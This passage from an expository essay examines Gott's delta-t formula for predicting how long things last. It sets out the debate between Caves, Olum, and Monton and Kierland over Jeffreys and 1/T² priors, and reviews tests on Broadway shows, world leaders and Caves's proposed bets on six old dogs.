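∫ λ e^(−λ t_past) × e^(−λ Y t_past) dt_past = 1/(1 + Y)

Caves explains that the starting expression describes an atom of unknown age, and that the integral averages over every age it might have. The decay rate λ drops out, which makes the result look universal. But if you learn that the atom is 15 minutes old, there is nothing left to average over, and its chance of lasting another t minutes is again e^(−λt).

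Caves reports that Gott, in his 1994 reply, limited the formula to cases where you don't know the decay rate. For these he proposed the Jeffreys prior, under which the probability of a total duration T is proportional to 1/T. This makes a duration of 1 to 10 years as likely as one of 10 to 100 years, or of 100 to 1,000. You reach the same prior by assuming exponential decay and giving the unknown rate λ a probability proportional to 1/λ.

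If r is uniform, the chance of finding a thing at any particular age is also proportional to 1/T, since a longer life has more ages to choose from. Multiplying the two gives the posterior:

p(T | t_past) ∝ (1/T) × (1/T) = 1/T², for T greater than t_past

A fraction 1/(1 + Y) of this distribution lies beyond (1 + Y) × t_past. This is the delta-t formula again, but this time it gives a forecast from a known age, provided you accept the prior.

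Gott defends the prior with a puzzle from the statistician Harold Jeffreys. A traveller in an unfamiliar town sees a tram numbered 100 and wonders how many trams the town has. The Jeffreys prior gives an even chance of 200 or more, as does assuming that the traveller is equally likely to see any tram. Gott concludes that this must be the right prior for all observers, because a poll of them would have to agree with the Copernican principle. Monton and Kierland point out that this reasoning is circular for anyone who wants an independent reason to believe the delta-t argument.

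Buch also objected that the probabilities in the Jeffreys prior don't add up to a finite number, because possible durations have no upper limit. Caves thinks Gott answered this correctly by pointing out that the posterior does add up to one and that a forecast requires only the posterior.

Gott also suggested cutting the prior off at a tiny duration and a huge one, such as 10^5,000,000 years. Olum (2000) argues in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* that someone watching the Wall go up in 1961 would then have had to give it about one chance in a million of lasting between one year and 100,000 years. A narrower range weakens the objection. If durations run from a day to ten billion years, the Jeffreys prior gives a new wall about a one in six chance of lasting between one and 100 years, which is low but not absurd.

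### Why Caves uses a different prior

Caves thinks the calculation with the Jeffreys prior fails to account for the fact that things that last longer are more likely to be in progress when you happen to look.

Suppose governments build two walls every year, one that will last ten years and one that will last 100. At any moment, ten short-lived walls and 100 long-lived ones are standing. If you come across a wall and don't know its age, it is therefore ten times as likely to be long-lived as short-lived. But only one wall of each kind is eight years old, so if you learn that yours is that age, the two kinds become equally likely, as they are among newly built walls.

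In general, finding a thing in progress multiplies the prior probability of each total duration T by T, and learning its age multiplies it by 1/T. These factors cancel, so you are left with your original prior, minus the durations the thing has already outlasted.

Olum makes the same correction and credits Buch with it, as does Gott. Caves, however, says Buch's derivation lacks the correction. In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom says he raised both this problem and the missing prior in 1997.

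Since the posterior has the same shape as the prior, Gott's forecasts require a prior proportional to 1/T², not 1/T. Under this prior, a thing's risk of ending per year is one divided by its age in years. The Wall's risk would have been one in eight in 1969, when it was eight years old, and one in 16 in 1977.

Caves shows that 1/T² is the only prior that leaves the probabilities unchanged when you stretch the past and the future by the same factor. This prior therefore suits something with no identifiable time scale, meaning no typical lifespan or other period that affects when it ends. Caves accepts that Gott's formula is then "your best bet" for predicting the future from the present age.

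Caves doesn't think the Wall was such a case. He says two time scales affect political structures, a generation (roughly 30 years) and a human lifetime, and a third affects physical structures, the time they take to erode. He accepts Gott's reasoning about the middle two quarters of the Wall's life for a visitor who doesn't know when construction began. But Gott did know, so according to Caves he was at a special time, eight years into the Wall's existence.

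"Special" is a confusing word here, since the eighth year need not have stood out in any way. Caves means that you use the age to rule out some durations and your prior to judge how likely each remaining one is. In his extreme example, terrorists lock you in a room with a timer that will release poison gas after 30 minutes. If you wake up and can't read the timer, it is reasonable to think you are equally likely to be at any point in the 30 minutes. If the timer shows that 20 minutes have passed, you have ten minutes left. The delta-t formula would still give you a one in three chance of having less than ten minutes and a two in three chance of having more.

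For most things the time scales are much vaguer than this, and Caves's own alternatives show how much the prediction then depends on judgment. Gott's formula gives *Nature* an even chance of publishing for at least another 123 years after 1993. If the risk of closure is constant and the average remaining life is 60 years, the chance is about 13%. Caves also tries a compromise in which the risk falls as the journal ages, but more slowly than under Gott's formula, and gets about 31%. He says the particular numbers aren't the point, but they do show that anyone who rejects Gott's prior has to choose another, often with little data.

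Gott replied in 2007 that the correction for things in progress applies only when you have data. He agrees that the two factors cancel if you know the decay rate. When the rate is unknown, he gives it a Jeffreys prior and finds that the prior for things in progress is still 1/T. But this calculation assumes that finding a thing in progress is no evidence about its decay rate. Things with low rates last longer, so you are more likely to find them in progress. Gott can keep his result only if he applies the Jeffreys prior from the start to the rates of things already in progress.

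### Monton and Kierland's defence

Monton and Kierland see nothing in Gott's argument that requires his prior to cover every wall anyone will ever build. It could cover only the walls that exist now. Such a prior would already account for long-lived walls being easier to find, so correcting for this again would be a mistake.

Monton and Kierland support the Jeffreys prior with a proof by the physicist E. T. Jaynes that it is the only prior that gives the same predictions whenever you arrive and the same numbers whatever unit of time you use. If you read a geyser's stopwatch as ten minutes and then notice that the unit is years, you should be willing to keep your forecast and change "minutes" to "years". They find this reasonable for a visitor who knows nothing about geysers, and they apply the prior to things in progress because the geysers the visitor sees are all in progress.

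If you multiply Caves's prior for all things, 1/T², by T to allow for the greater chance of finding long-lived things in progress, you get their prior, 1/T. Caves noted this equivalence in 2008. The two priors give the same forecast from a known age, as long as 1/T² is applied to all things and 1/T to things found in progress.

Monton and Kierland have other replies to Caves and Olum in case this one fails. The correction assumes that such things start at times spread evenly through history. If you knew that every wall ever built was standing today, long-lived walls would have no advantage, and the correction would disappear. The two factors also wouldn't cancel if you were more likely to come across a thing at some stages of its life than at others, for example because tourists mostly visited new walls. These replies show that the cancellation isn't guaranteed, but they depend on knowing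 something about how walls are built or visited, so they don't help a tourist who knows only the age.

Monton and Kierland also check that the formula is consistent over time. Suppose you had used it in 1969, when the Wall was eight years old, and then learned in 1977 that the Wall was still standing. You could update your old forecast or start again with the Jeffreys prior and an age of 16. Both methods give the same answer, so Gott isn't breaking the rules of probability by returning to the prior each time.

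Monton and Kierland's main conclusion is weaker than Gott's. They think an older thing will often have a longer future, even when Gott's exact numbers are wrong, and they call this change in the forecast a "Gott-like shift". Caves and Olum can accept this conclusion. If half of all walls last five years and half last 100, learning that a wall is eight years old rules out the first kind and greatly lengthens its expected future. Monton and Kierland therefore overstate the disagreement when they describe Caves and Olum as holding that present age gives no information about future duration. In Caves and Olum's analysis, the age rules out short durations, and with many priors that is enough to make a longer future more likely.

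Caves and Monton and Kierland still disagree about when to use a scale-free prior and what justifies it. Caves thinks the Copernican principle becomes irrelevant once we know the age, and that most of Gott's examples have obvious time scales. Monton and Kierland think assuming ignorance of the time scale is a reasonable starting point for things in progress, and often roughly right even when we know a little more. They admit that Jaynes's proof "is not typically applicable in practice", because we usually know too much.

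Caves reads Gott's formula as a universal rule and lists the many things Gott has applied it to, including himself at age 46. Monton and Kierland think this reading is uncharitable, because Gott says that better data should take precedence.

Caves has the better argument about the Wall. To use the scale-free prior in 1969, Gott had to assume that an eight-year-old wall was as likely to last another eight years as an 800-year-old wall was to last another 800. A visitor who knew that a government had built the Wall to stop its citizens from leaving had some reason to doubt that assumption, but not enough information to say what the odds should be instead.

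### Plays, world leaders and dogs

On the day the *Nature* paper came out, Gott found 44 Broadway and off-Broadway shows listed in *The New Yorker* and called each theatre to ask when the show had opened. Ferris reports that 36 of them had closed, all within the 95% limits. By Gott's 2007 paper, 40 had closed, still all within the limits. *Marisol* had been running for seven days and lasted another ten, while *Cats* had been running for 3,885 days and lasted another 2,663.

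Gott also looked at the 313 heads of state and government who were in power that day. The 95% limits were right for 295 and wrong for 17, a success rate of 94.55%, with one case undecided. This count assumes that no leader still in office would stay there past age 100.

These results are close to what Gott predicted, but Caves would have predicted them too. Both samples include everything in progress on one date, whatever its age. If things start at a steady rate, r will be roughly uniform across such a sample, and about 95% of cases will fall within the limits no matter how long things of that kind usually last. Similarly, the 50% limits would be right for about half of a large sample of walls with a constant risk of collapse, even though the chance that they are right for an eight-year-old wall could be 68% or 19%.

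The formula can be accurate for a whole population and still be badly wrong about people of a particular age. Gott calculated that the 95% limits would be right for 96% of everyone alive in 1993, with more failures among the very young and the very old. Yet the formula gives a 60-year-old an even chance of living to 120.

To test forecasts from a known age, you would need to group the cases by age. For example, you could take all the leaders who had been in office for about a year and see whether half of them lasted at least another year. Gott's 2007 paper gives only the overall rate for the leaders.

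Olum did something closer to this for Broadway, collecting the running times of shows that opened between June 1970 and May 1990. The most common length was around 50 to 100 days, a peak that the Jeffreys prior lacks. Beyond the peak, and leaving out a few very long runs, the probability of a total run T fell roughly as 1/T^1.7, which is close to Caves's 1/T². On that curve, a show already past the peak had about a 62% chance of doubling its run, compared with 50% under Gott's formula. So the formula works fairly well for established shows, because their running times happen to follow a similar pattern.

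The formula does much worse for new shows. For a show that has been open for four days, it gives a 97.5% chance of closing within another 156 days, whereas Olum's data give 78%. (His paper says 44 days, but the formula's limit is 39 times the show's current age, which is 156 days.) He adds that few of the shows in Gott's sample were that new, so the sample was unlikely to reveal the error.

Caves tested the known-age version with dogs. He collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his university department, had the list notarized in December 1999, and picked the six that were over ten years old. The formula gave each of these dogs an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 per dog that it would not live that long, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour.

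If Gott believed the formula, he should have expected to gain $500 per bet, or $3,000 in all, with only an 11% chance of a net loss. (Caves's 2000 preprint gives the expected total as $6,000, which his 2008 paper corrects.) Gott declined, telling Glanz, "I just don't do bets." All six dogs had died by the time Caves checked in 2008, so Gott would have lost $6,000.

Gott objected that the formula applies to a random dog, or to all 24 together, and that the oldest dogs are special by definition. He expected the 95% limits to be right for at least 22 of the 24. That is a fair defence of using the formula when the age is unknown, which Caves accepts. But if the formula gave the right chances for a dog of any known age, choosing the dogs by age couldn't make it fail. And Gott used the Wall's own age in his forecast, rather than averaging over walls of all ages.

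Everyone knows roughly how long dogs live, and Monton and Kierland would use that knowledge instead of the formula. So the bets don't show that the formula fails when you know only a thing's age.

The dogs also show how easily a forecast can fall within the 95% limits. For a 12-year-old dog, the limits on its remaining life are about four months and 468 years. If the dog dies at 14, the forecast counts as a success, even though the formula gave the dog an even chance of reaching 24.
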